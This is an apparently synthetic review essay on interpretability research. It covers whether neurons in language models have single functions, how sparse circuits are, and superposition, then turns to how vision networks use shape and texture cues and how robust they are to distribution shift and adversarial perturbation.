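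Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. Roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining variety to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's function branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

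As Cammarata says, the 90% depends heavily on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the answer depends on which activations researchers consider weak enough to ignore. The "do it yourself" neuron makes sense to someone who knows how it developed, but someone who saw only its inputs could reasonably call it polysemantic. If "related" is defined broadly enough, few neurons would count as having more than one job.

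Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, avoid some of this problem by examining what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but both answers contain "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper), and the neuron makes the model more likely to produce that name in both cases. An automatically generated description of the neuron, based on the inputs that activate it, doesn't mention the name.

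In about 1% or less of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled during Anthropic's fellowship programme, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They interpreted the added vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which uses average derivatives to estimate how a change at one layer affects the model's later output. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, some text positions in that average add enough noise to corrupt it, and the researchers have since developed a version that filters them out. The 1% figure also doesn't show that each neuron has only one function, because it doesn't count cases where a neuron responds to two unrelated subjects on different occasions.

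A third approach looks at a neuron's connections. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends every token to a few of them. The researchers traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later neurons use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, one neuron responds mostly to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

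Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether the descriptions were accurate enough to be useful. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Agents also used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

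Random text is an easy comparison, because a description only has to be roughly right to separate passages about Colorado from random text. Separating them from passages about Utah would be harder. An accuracy of 95% can also be less useful than it sounds. If a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the predictions are wrong 5% of the time whether or not it is active, the model would pick about 51 of every 1,000 passages, and only about one of those would activate the neuron. The passages written to fit the description are stronger evidence, because a wrong description would be unlikely to produce record activations.

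The three approaches define a single job differently:

| Study | What counts as one job | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Inputs that activate one pole have a common theme | About 90% of poles have one main job |
| Shone and Dunlap | The neuron adds one concept at a time | Two unrelated concepts in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer |
| Tigges and colleagues | The neuron works with other neurons in one way | Most neurons have one mode or one dominant mode |

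They agree that neurons are much more orderly than researchers believed in 2023. The agreement is not fully independent, since Cammarata also co-wrote the study by Tigges and colleagues, and all of them work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Shone and Dunlap work elsewhere and reached a similar conclusion.

In a mixture-of-experts model, neurons may look selective partly because the router sorts the tokens first. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how selective neurons are by checking whether their strongest activations fall on only a few different tokens. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sent them. In two models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore came from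 sorting the tokens beforehand. The test did not include the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, whose router depends much less on which token it receives. inneratom-ai also plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure by labelling neurons.

### How many neurons act at once

Even if every neuron had one job, a researcher would have to know how many of them matter for a given output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, counted them for a simple grammatical task in Llama 3.1 8B. In a sentence such as "The athlete that the managers like …", the model should continue with "does" instead of "do", because the subject is the athlete. Arora and colleagues measured m, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. They then kept only the neurons in a proposed circuit and set all others to their average activation:

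faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

Here m_none is the result with every neuron set to its average. If the full model gives 4, the averages alone give 0 and the circuit gives 3.8, the faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also removed the circuit and kept everything else. If the circuit is complete, the same fraction should then be close to zero.

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller. Neurons had done much worse in earlier comparisons, and Arora and colleagues found two reasons. One was that researchers had often used the output of the whole MLP instead of the activations of its hidden neurons. The non-linear function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with single neurons, but nothing has the same effect on single numbers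 in the output. Switching to the hidden neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The other reason was the method for choosing neurons. To estimate how much each neuron matters, researchers multiply the change in its activation between two versions of a sentence by the derivative of m with respect to that activation. Arora and colleagues calculated this derivative while holding the model's non-linear parts fixed at their values for that sentence. This needed one backward pass instead of ten and picked better neurons. They tested those neurons in the original model, so errors in the approximation couldn't make a circuit look better than it was.

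Tigges and colleagues examined ordinary text instead of one grammatical choice. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the selected experts, or 320 out of 4,096 per layer, and silenced the rest. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

Whether 2.9% is small depends on the comparison. On a loss of 2, it would be 0.058, more than the 0.037 that Liu and Gore's estimates give for doubling a model's depth from 40 to 80 layers. Bushnaq's warning about SAEs also applies here. The 7.8% also excludes a shared expert, which processes every token and which the researchers left untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that with this expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient and lowers the share to 12%.

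inneratom-ai then used the same limit of 2.9% on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Every family of dense models, which have no separate experts, showed an increase:

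| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The fixed percentage may exaggerate the trend. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% limit allowed them a smaller absolute rise. The limit would be 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3 but only 0.058 for one with a loss of 2. This seems unlikely to explain a 20-fold increase.

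The counts of 200 neurons in the grammar circuit and 286,000 in Gemma are compatible because the two studies tested different things. Arora and colleagues asked what makes a model prefer one verb form to another. They held the neurons outside the circuit at their average values for similar sentences, so those neurons could still provide whatever the sentences had in common, including the fact that a verb comes next. inneratom-ai set the silenced neurons to zero and required the model to predict all of its text nearly as well as before. A small circuit can therefore explain one choice, even though a complete account of a single token would involve far more neurons than a person could examine.

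### Following a whole computation

Arora and colleagues also repeated the experiment about the capital of the state containing Dallas, using neurons. Their method selected 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B for this question, after they excluded 12 others by hand. They then picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with learned features in Claude: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital, and saying Austin. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer.

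Across 50 questions of this kind, changing the activation of a single neuron from the "saying a capital" group also made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most cases. Two very different methods found similar steps in two different models, which makes it more likely that the steps are real.

However, the neurons in a group don't always match the group's name. The Dallas group has two neurons. According to their descriptions, one responds primarily to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the neurons in the group for saying Austin is described as responding to words ending in "un". These descriptions may be incomplete, as the one for the "John" neuron was. But if they are right, the model represents Dallas through a combination of neurons, none of which responds specifically to Dallas. Each neuron could then be readable even if the concept a researcher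 cares about is a pattern across several of them.

Shone and Dunlap report something similar for facts. Researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable.

The connections are an even bigger obstacle. For the grammar task, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 most important neurons and needed about 100,000 of their connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily, and think researchers need better ways to group and describe the neurons.

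Even if neurons themselves are free of superposition, it may occur in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it there because the need for compression is much greater. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons add their outputs to a stream of only 4,096 numbers, or 112 neurons for each number, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the benefit to the network.

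Overlap in the stream makes a network's weights misleading. The direct connection between an earlier neuron and a later one is the dot product of the vector the earlier neuron adds to the stream and the weight vector the later neuron applies to it. If the earlier neuron adds a_1 from the three-feature example and the later one responds to a_2, this connection is −0.5, even if the two features are unrelated. Llama 3.1 8B has about 100 billion pairs of an earlier and a later neuron, so a researcher reading the network directly from its weights would find an enormous number of accidental connections.

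In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call connections between parts of a network interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Two parts that are never active together can still have a strong connection that looks meaningful. Anthropic researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer small enough to study these weights directly, and scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether that effect helps. If researchers could identify interference reliably in a large model, they could remove it and see which connections the model depends on. Without a way to do this, they can't read the whole network like a computer program, even if they can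 read its neurons.

Partial readings can be useful before anyone can explain a model completely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons can help detect harmful text and find hidden behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the goal of complete explanation and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for people to check in its text. The change reflects urgency and doesn't prove that a complete explanation is impossible.

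## Whether image networks use the cues and categories people use

A network can have a readable neuron for wheels without recognizing cars the way people do. According to the 2015 review by LeCun and colleagues, later layers detect objects as combinations of familiar parts, so the arrangement of the wheels and windows should matter. But a network could also reach the right answer from patches of paint, glass and rubber, wherever they appear in the photograph. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, called these explanations the shape hypothesis and the texture hypothesis, and designed an experiment to decide between them. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks.)

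### A cat with elephant skin

Networks trained on photographs do badly on silhouettes and line drawings. This may be because such images contain little or no texture, or because they differ from the training photographs in other ways. To separate these explanations, Geirhos and colleagues made more natural-looking images in which the shape and texture come from different objects. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One of their images has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

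They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 pictures of textures, all of which the four networks in the test could classify correctly on their own. People and networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. The measure of their preference is

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

where n_shape counts the answers that match the image's shape and n_texture counts those that match its texture. Suppose a network's answer matches the shape for 110 of 1,000 images, the texture for 390 and neither for 500. Its shape bias is 110/500, or 22%. The 500 wrong answers don't affect the result.

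Shape bias was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50 (a residual network with 50 layers), and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped predict the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylized images had a shape bias of 81%. Without further training, its top five predictions included the right class for 82.6% of ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs did so for only 16.4% of the stylized images. The bias toward texture therefore came from the training data, not the architecture.

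### Classifying from small patches

ImageNet may encourage this preference because a network can do well on it without learning how parts fit together. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, demonstrated this with BagNets, modified versions of ResNet-50 that process an image as a collection of small patches. The score for class c is

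score_c = (1/N) Σ w_c · f(p_i)

Here f(p_i) is a list of 2,048 numbers that the network computes from patch p_i, w_c is a learned list of weights for the class, and N is the number of patches. Because the score is an average over patches, it doesn't depend on where each patch is in the image. An image of five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle would.

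A BagNet using patches of 33×33 pixels, each about 2% of a standard 224×224 photograph, included the right class in its five best guesses 87.6% of the time. With patches of 17×17 pixels, it did so 80.5% of the time, about as often as the network that won the 2012 competition. The patches that contributed most to identifying a tench, a large fish, often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold up their catch for the camera.

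Geirhos and colleagues also trained and tested BagNets on stylized images. (Their figures for ordinary photographs differ slightly from Brendel and Bethge's.)

| Network | Ordinary photographs | Stylized images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33×33 patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17×17 patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9×9 patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Small patches are nearly sufficient for ordinary photographs but not for stylized ones, which force a network to combine information over longer distances.

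A BagNet's accuracy shows what ImageNet requires, but ordinary networks could learn more than that. Brendel and Bethge found that VGG-16, one of Simonyan and Zisserman's networks, mostly hadn't. When they scrambled photographs to keep local features but destroy the overall shape, its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognize. Image regions more than 30 pixels apart also had nearly independent effects on VGG-16's output. Deeper and more accurate networks combined distant regions more. A patch of 33×33 pixels can contain an eye or a beak, so even a BagNet may use the shapes of small parts as well as texture.

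### Why a higher shape bias can mislead

Newer models have a much higher shape bias. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for one version of its model, the highest of any image network at the time. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that vision-language models, which process both images and text, also lean towards shape, and that the wording of the prompt can change how strongly. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that small image networks shifted towards shape in a similar way when language guided their training.

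However, shape bias is a ratio, so it also rises when a network gets worse at recognizing textures. *FlexiViT* (2022) describes a vision transformer that can divide an image into patches of different sizes. Larger patches increased its shape bias, mainly because the model matched fewer textures.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, noting that a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. They also found problems with the test images. When they asked people to identify the textures, agreement was only 0.29, compared with 0.73 for shapes, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

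Measured shape bias also depends on which answers the networks are allowed to give. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet class, they matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, on average. When Kim and colleagues limited the choice to a few classes, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, the shape bias of the same networks on the same images would be 16% with all classes allowed and 40% with only a few.

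Kim and colleagues propose testing shape and texture separately. They collected 6,000 images in 20 classes, half easiest to recognize by shape and half by texture, and removed the other cue from each. A network's score for an image is one divided by the rank it gives the correct class, so ranking that class third scores 1/3. Each network gets a shape score and a texture score, and it can do well on both.

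### Removing a cue instead of contradicting it

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to forcing a choice between cues at all. When two cues conflict, a network may follow the more conspicuous one, even if it depends more on the other in ordinary photographs. They also argue that the original experiment favoured texture for networks and shape for people:

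- The "textures" included colours and pieces of outline.
- Style transfer put the texture in the background as well as on the object, which gave networks more evidence for it.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained:

relative accuracy = accuracy without the cue / accuracy on the original images

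The researchers disrupted overall shape by cutting each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6×6 grid also disrupted the shapes of smaller parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered images, and this time people chose from written category names.

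| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision Transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (trained on images and text) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape. Better training reduces this dependence without changing the architecture, and CLIP's results are close to people's. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

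The comparison between shape and texture is not quite fair, because the methods removed different amounts of each. By the researchers' own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of an image's texture, while shuffling a 6×6 grid left only about 18% of its shape. A stronger filter might have lowered accuracy more. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces. Comparing people with networks avoids the problem of unequal removal, since both classified the same images. Reducing texture lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about 20% and people's by only 2%. So the network depended on texture more than people do, even if it depended on local shape still more.

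The experiment also shows little about sensitivity to the arrangement of large parts. People lost less than 4% of their accuracy when the nine large pieces changed places, presumably because a single piece often showed enough of the object to identify it. Testing this sensitivity requires images that cannot be identified from a single piece.

### Visual anagrams

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) created such images in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. Each pair shows the same 16 square pieces in two arrangements, one of which might look like a wolf and the other like an elephant. They made the pairs with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. At each step, the model estimated what to remove to make the picture more like a wolf and what to remove to make the rearranged picture more like an elephant,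 then combined the two estimates.

A network gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly:

configural shape score = pairs with both pictures correct / all pairs

There are nine animal categories, so guessing would succeed for 1/9 × 1/9 of the pairs, or about 1.2%. A network that always gave the same answer for the same pieces would score zero. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models on 72 pairs, with these results for some of them:

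| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Matching images with text | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | 16.7% |
| BagNet, 33×33 patches | Labelled images | 5.5% |

The best models performed nearly as well as people. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs doesn't explain the differences between models, since SigLIP classified 75.0% correctly and the ViT trained on labels 76.4%.

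A network with a high shape bias is not necessarily sensitive to the arrangement of parts. Training on stylized images greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score, as did two other methods of raising shape bias. Across all models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. Doshi and colleagues also retested ordinary networks on cue-conflict images without background texture. This raised their shape bias about as much as stylized training did, even though the networks had not changed, which supports Burgert and colleagues' objection to the background texture.

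A network trained on photographs may also score low on the anagrams because the pictures look like paintings, even if it is sensitive to how the pieces are arranged. A network that recognized each picture with a probability of 49%, independently of the other picture in the pair, would score about 24%, roughly what the ViT trained on labels scored. Doshi and colleagues therefore examined activations. In ResNet-50, two different animals made from the same pieces had more similar activations than two pictures of the same animal made from different pieces, all the way to the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, a model trained on images and text that also scored 77.8%, this was true only in the early layers. Past the middle of the network, the activations for pictures of the same animal became more similar, and by the end, sharing pieces hardly affected similarity.

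This is close to the progression the 2015 review described, and it depends on communication between distant parts of the image. Doshi and colleagues restricted each patch's attention in single layers of DINOv2 to patches one or two steps away. Doing this in a middle layer sharply lowered the anagram score. Restricting attention to more distant patches made little difference.

But the experiment tested the arrangement of whole objects, so it doesn't show that the model first detects parts such as a leg or an ear and then combines them. Doshi and colleagues leave that question to future work. The results also cover only nine kinds of animal.

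*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) offers further evidence that recent models use shape. Probes trained to tell objects from their backgrounds using the models' activations still worked, in most models, on images with randomly replaced textures. The activations in these models therefore separate objects from backgrounds without relying on texture, though probes can't show whether the models use this information to classify an image.

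The layer that best matches human perception depends on the model. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026) compared network activations with people's behaviour in experiments on geometric shapes. The last layer matched best in every convolutional network, while the middle layers matched best in vision transformers trained on images and text. Skean and colleagues found a similar peak in the middle layers of language models.

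### Images that are alike only to a network

A network may respond to the right shapes in photographs and still treat very different images as equivalent. Some of this is useful, since a network that recognizes chairs should ignore the direction of the light. An invariance is a change in the input that leaves a representation the same, and later layers need more invariances to be more abstract. If a network had learned the same invariances as people, any two images with the same late-layer activations should look like the same kind of object to a person.

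Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this with model metamers, inputs that differ physically but produce nearly the same activations at a chosen layer. They made them as follows:

1. Run a photograph through the network and record the activations at one layer.
2. Start with an image of random noise.
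3. Use gradient descent to change the pixels, keeping the weights fixed, until the noise image produces nearly the same activations at that layer.
4. Check that the network assigns both images to the same class.
5. Ask people to assign the new image to one of 16 categories.

Later layers receive only the chosen layer's output, so their activations also match. Metamers are the reverse of adversarial examples, because they can look completely different to a person while the network classifies them the same way.

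People could recognize metamers from the early layers of ten image networks, which still resembled the original photographs. They recognized fewer from deeper layers, and their accuracy was close to chance for the latest layers, where many metamers looked like noise. Results were similar for sounds in two networks trained to recognize spoken words, and for image networks trained without labels, including some that had learned to represent altered versions of the same photograph similarly.

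Training on stylized images didn't make metamers easier for people to recognize, so the networks' preference for texture can't explain the difficulty. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify adversarial examples correctly, helped considerably, but people still recognized late-layer metamers less well than natural images.

Other networks usually couldn't recognize an ordinary ResNet-50's late-layer metamers either. Networks evidently learn many invariances that the task doesn't require and that differ between networks. By contrast, the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues studied are useful enough for a second network to learn and apply to ordinary photographs.

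Human vision could also have invariances that vary from person to person, but nobody can check, because making metamers requires access to a system's weights and activations. Feather and colleagues still attribute the mismatch to the networks, since changes to training and architecture reduced it. However, the search for metamers starts from noise and may find images unlike anything a camera would produce. Metamers show that late layers discard information people need to recognize an object, but not how often this causes errors on photographs, where the discarded information may be easy to infer from what remains.

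### The levels of human categories

People organize objects at several levels. A Samoyed, for example, is a dog, an animal and a living thing. Doimo and colleagues found that image networks also group related classes. These groups may differ from the ones people use.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, compared image networks with people using an odd-one-out task. A person looks at three images and picks the one that fits least well with the others. For a network, the researchers find the two images with the most similar representations and count the third as its choice. They collected human answers to questions that compared broadly different categories, required fine distinctions within a category, or tested where one category ends and another begins.

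They then retrained the networks to match human similarity judgements. Since collecting enough judgements would have been expensive, they first adjusted a large image model, the teacher, to imitate an existing set of human answers. It matched 61.7% of answers it had not been trained on, close to the estimated maximum of 66.7% given how much people disagree. They used the teacher to group ImageNet photographs into clusters and to generate similarity judgements for large numbers of new triplets drawn from them. They then trained other networks to reproduce these judgements, a method they call AligNet.

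The table gives the range, across networks, of how often a network made the same choice as most people. Random choices would match a third of the time.

| Type of question | Before retraining | After retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within a category | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| At a category boundary | 70.4% to 93.7% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

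A network can exceed the agreement among people because its target is the majority's answer, which individuals often don't give. Before retraining, the networks did best at category boundaries, the distinction closest to ordinary classification. On broad categories, the weakest network was hardly better than chance. It placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After retraining, it placed them closer to other animals.

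Two newer and larger Google models that process text and images, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the same weakness. They did about as well as the better image networks or slightly better, but clearly worse than the retrained ones.

Retraining also made the networks' uncertainty correlate more strongly with people's response times, a measure that doesn't depend on the networks' choices. People take longer to answer hard questions, so a network with similar representations should be less certain about the same questions. For broad categories, the correlation was at most 0.18 before retraining and about 0.5 afterwards.

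Retraining with the human categories also usually made networks more accurate when they had only one labelled example of each class. Across ten collections of images, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, and DINOv2's accuracy rose 2.7-fold on one collection of pet photographs. This suggests that the original representations lacked structure that would have helped with new tasks, though the gains don't show which part of the new structure was responsible.

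In an earlier version of the paper, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) concluded that hierarchical representations can emerge in a system without built-in hierarchical structure or explicit training on the hierarchy. The experiment supports this only in a limited sense. The networks received no list of categories and subcategories, but the teacher's clusters and similarity judgements already reflected how people group objects. The networks could represent the human hierarchy once the training data contained it, whereas ordinary training on photographs, labels or captions had left much of it out.

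## Whether learned features hold up when inputs change

A network that places lizards near plants can still label both correctly if new photographs resemble the ones it learned from. The reliable-features assumption concerns photographs that don't, and researchers have tested it with three kinds of change:

- *Natural shift:* someone collects the images differently, for example with another camera, in another hospital, or by gathering paintings instead of photographs.
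- *Corruption:* a program damages the images without regard to the network, for example with blur, noise or heavy compression.
- *Adversarial alteration:* an attacker uses the network itself to compute a small change that makes it fail.

### Accuracy on old and new test sets

Most networks lose accuracy under a natural shift, so researchers ask whether a network loses less than expected. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) plots models from a collection of 204 as points. A point's horizontal position is the model's accuracy on the standard test set, and its vertical position is the accuracy on a shifted one. Models with ordinary training lie close to a line (straight once the axes are suitably rescaled), so accuracy on the old test predicts accuracy on the new one. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line:

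effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the standard test)

Here β gives the height of the line. Suppose models with 70% accuracy on the standard test usually get 50% on the shifted one, and models with 60% usually get 38%. If a training method lowers a model's standard accuracy from 70% to 60% and its shifted accuracy from 50% to 45%, its effective robustness is 7 points (45 − 38), even though the model got worse on both tests. The 2020 paper therefore also measures relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy, which here is −5 points. Few models in the collection improved on both measures, and none improved on both by much.

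CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was much more accurate on shifted images than its accuracy on standard test images would predict. It learned to match images from the web with the text that accompanied them. To classify a photograph, it compares the photograph's vector with the vectors for descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. According to *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), other models trained on images and text were also very robust, but none was more robust than CLIP.

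### Why CLIP did better

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in its training images, its use of captions and its contrastive objective, which pulls matching images and texts together and pushes others apart. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports experiments that tested these differences separately. In one, the researchers trained models on ImageNet photographs paired with captions. These models lacked CLIP's robustness, which is evidence that neither language nor the contrastive objective caused it. Switching to YFCC, a collection of photographs from Flickr, changed robustness substantially, and the number of training images could not explain the gain. The paper concludes that the choice of training images had the largest effect, and that captions help mainly by making it easier to assemble a large collection.

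The 2023 paper gives a more cautious account. It describes an argument that robustness comes mainly from the diversity of the images, but notes that important experiments used models with low accuracy, and it calls the cause of CLIP's advantage an open question. The evidence favours the data over the objective as the explanation, although language could have a larger effect in strong models than the small one seen in weak models.

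Varied training data could help in two ways. A network trained on pictures of dogs in many settings may learn features that also work in new settings. Or the training data may already include the settings used in the test. For example, a network trained on thousands of sketches from the web may recognize a sketch of a dog better than one trained on ImageNet photographs, even if its features work no better on unfamiliar kinds of images.

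### Corruptions, familiar and new

The standard test for corruptions is ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet photographs. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists how often 36 models failed on it, including these:

| Model | Training data | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 39.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million web images with text | 38.4% |
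| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 2 billion web images with text | 37.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B (images and text) | Many sources | 32.2% |
| SigLIP 2, large version | Web images with text | 16.7% |
| DINOv2, smallest version | 142 million images | 28.3% |
| DINOv2, largest version | The same 142 million images | 9.6% |

Training the small CLIP model on five times as many image-text pairs barely helped, while the largest DINOv2 model failed a third as often as the smallest. More data of the same kind is evidently not enough, and model size also matters. But these comparisons are between finished models, some of which also differ in other ways.

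Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests unfamiliar damage, because training sets collected from the web are full of blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. They designed six artificial distortions unlikely to appear on the web. For example, "Mosaic" rebuilds an image from small pictures of similar colour, "Stickers" covers it with patches of other images, and "Vertical Lines" redraws it as bent line segments. Each distortion has five strengths, and networks must choose among 16 broad classes, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

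They tested one large vision transformer, pretrained on two billion image-text pairs, before and after further training on the distortions themselves:

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
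| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The distorted images still contained enough information to identify most objects, which means that much of the network's original failure came from unfamiliarity with the distortions. This supports the less flattering explanation of why varied training data helps, which is that it includes the kinds of images used in the test. Li and colleagues caution that the retrained network probably uses cues specific to the distortions.

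Despite the low scores, the best of 58 models clearly beat the best of 19 people on Stickers, Geometric Shapes and Luminance Checkerboard. The best model and the best person were about equal on the other three distortions, with people ahead on the strongest version of Vertical Lines. The people saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then chose a class. The best model could differ between conditions, so these results don't show that any one network reliably matches people. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two multimodal models from 2024, also had difficulty with the distortions.

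People and networks also made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured the overlap with error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A person and a network agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of images. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. The measured values ranged from 0 to 0.4, the same range that earlier work had found for older, less accurate models, so the newer networks' errors had not become more like people's.

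### Training against the worst case

Corruptions ignore the network's weaknesses, whereas an adversarial attack searches for them. For an image x with label y, a network f with weights θ has the worst-case loss

max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

L is the ordinary loss, δ is the change to the image, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value. The limit on that change is ε, which is usually 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so an attacker may change every value in the image by up to 8. On ImageNet the usual limit is 4/255.

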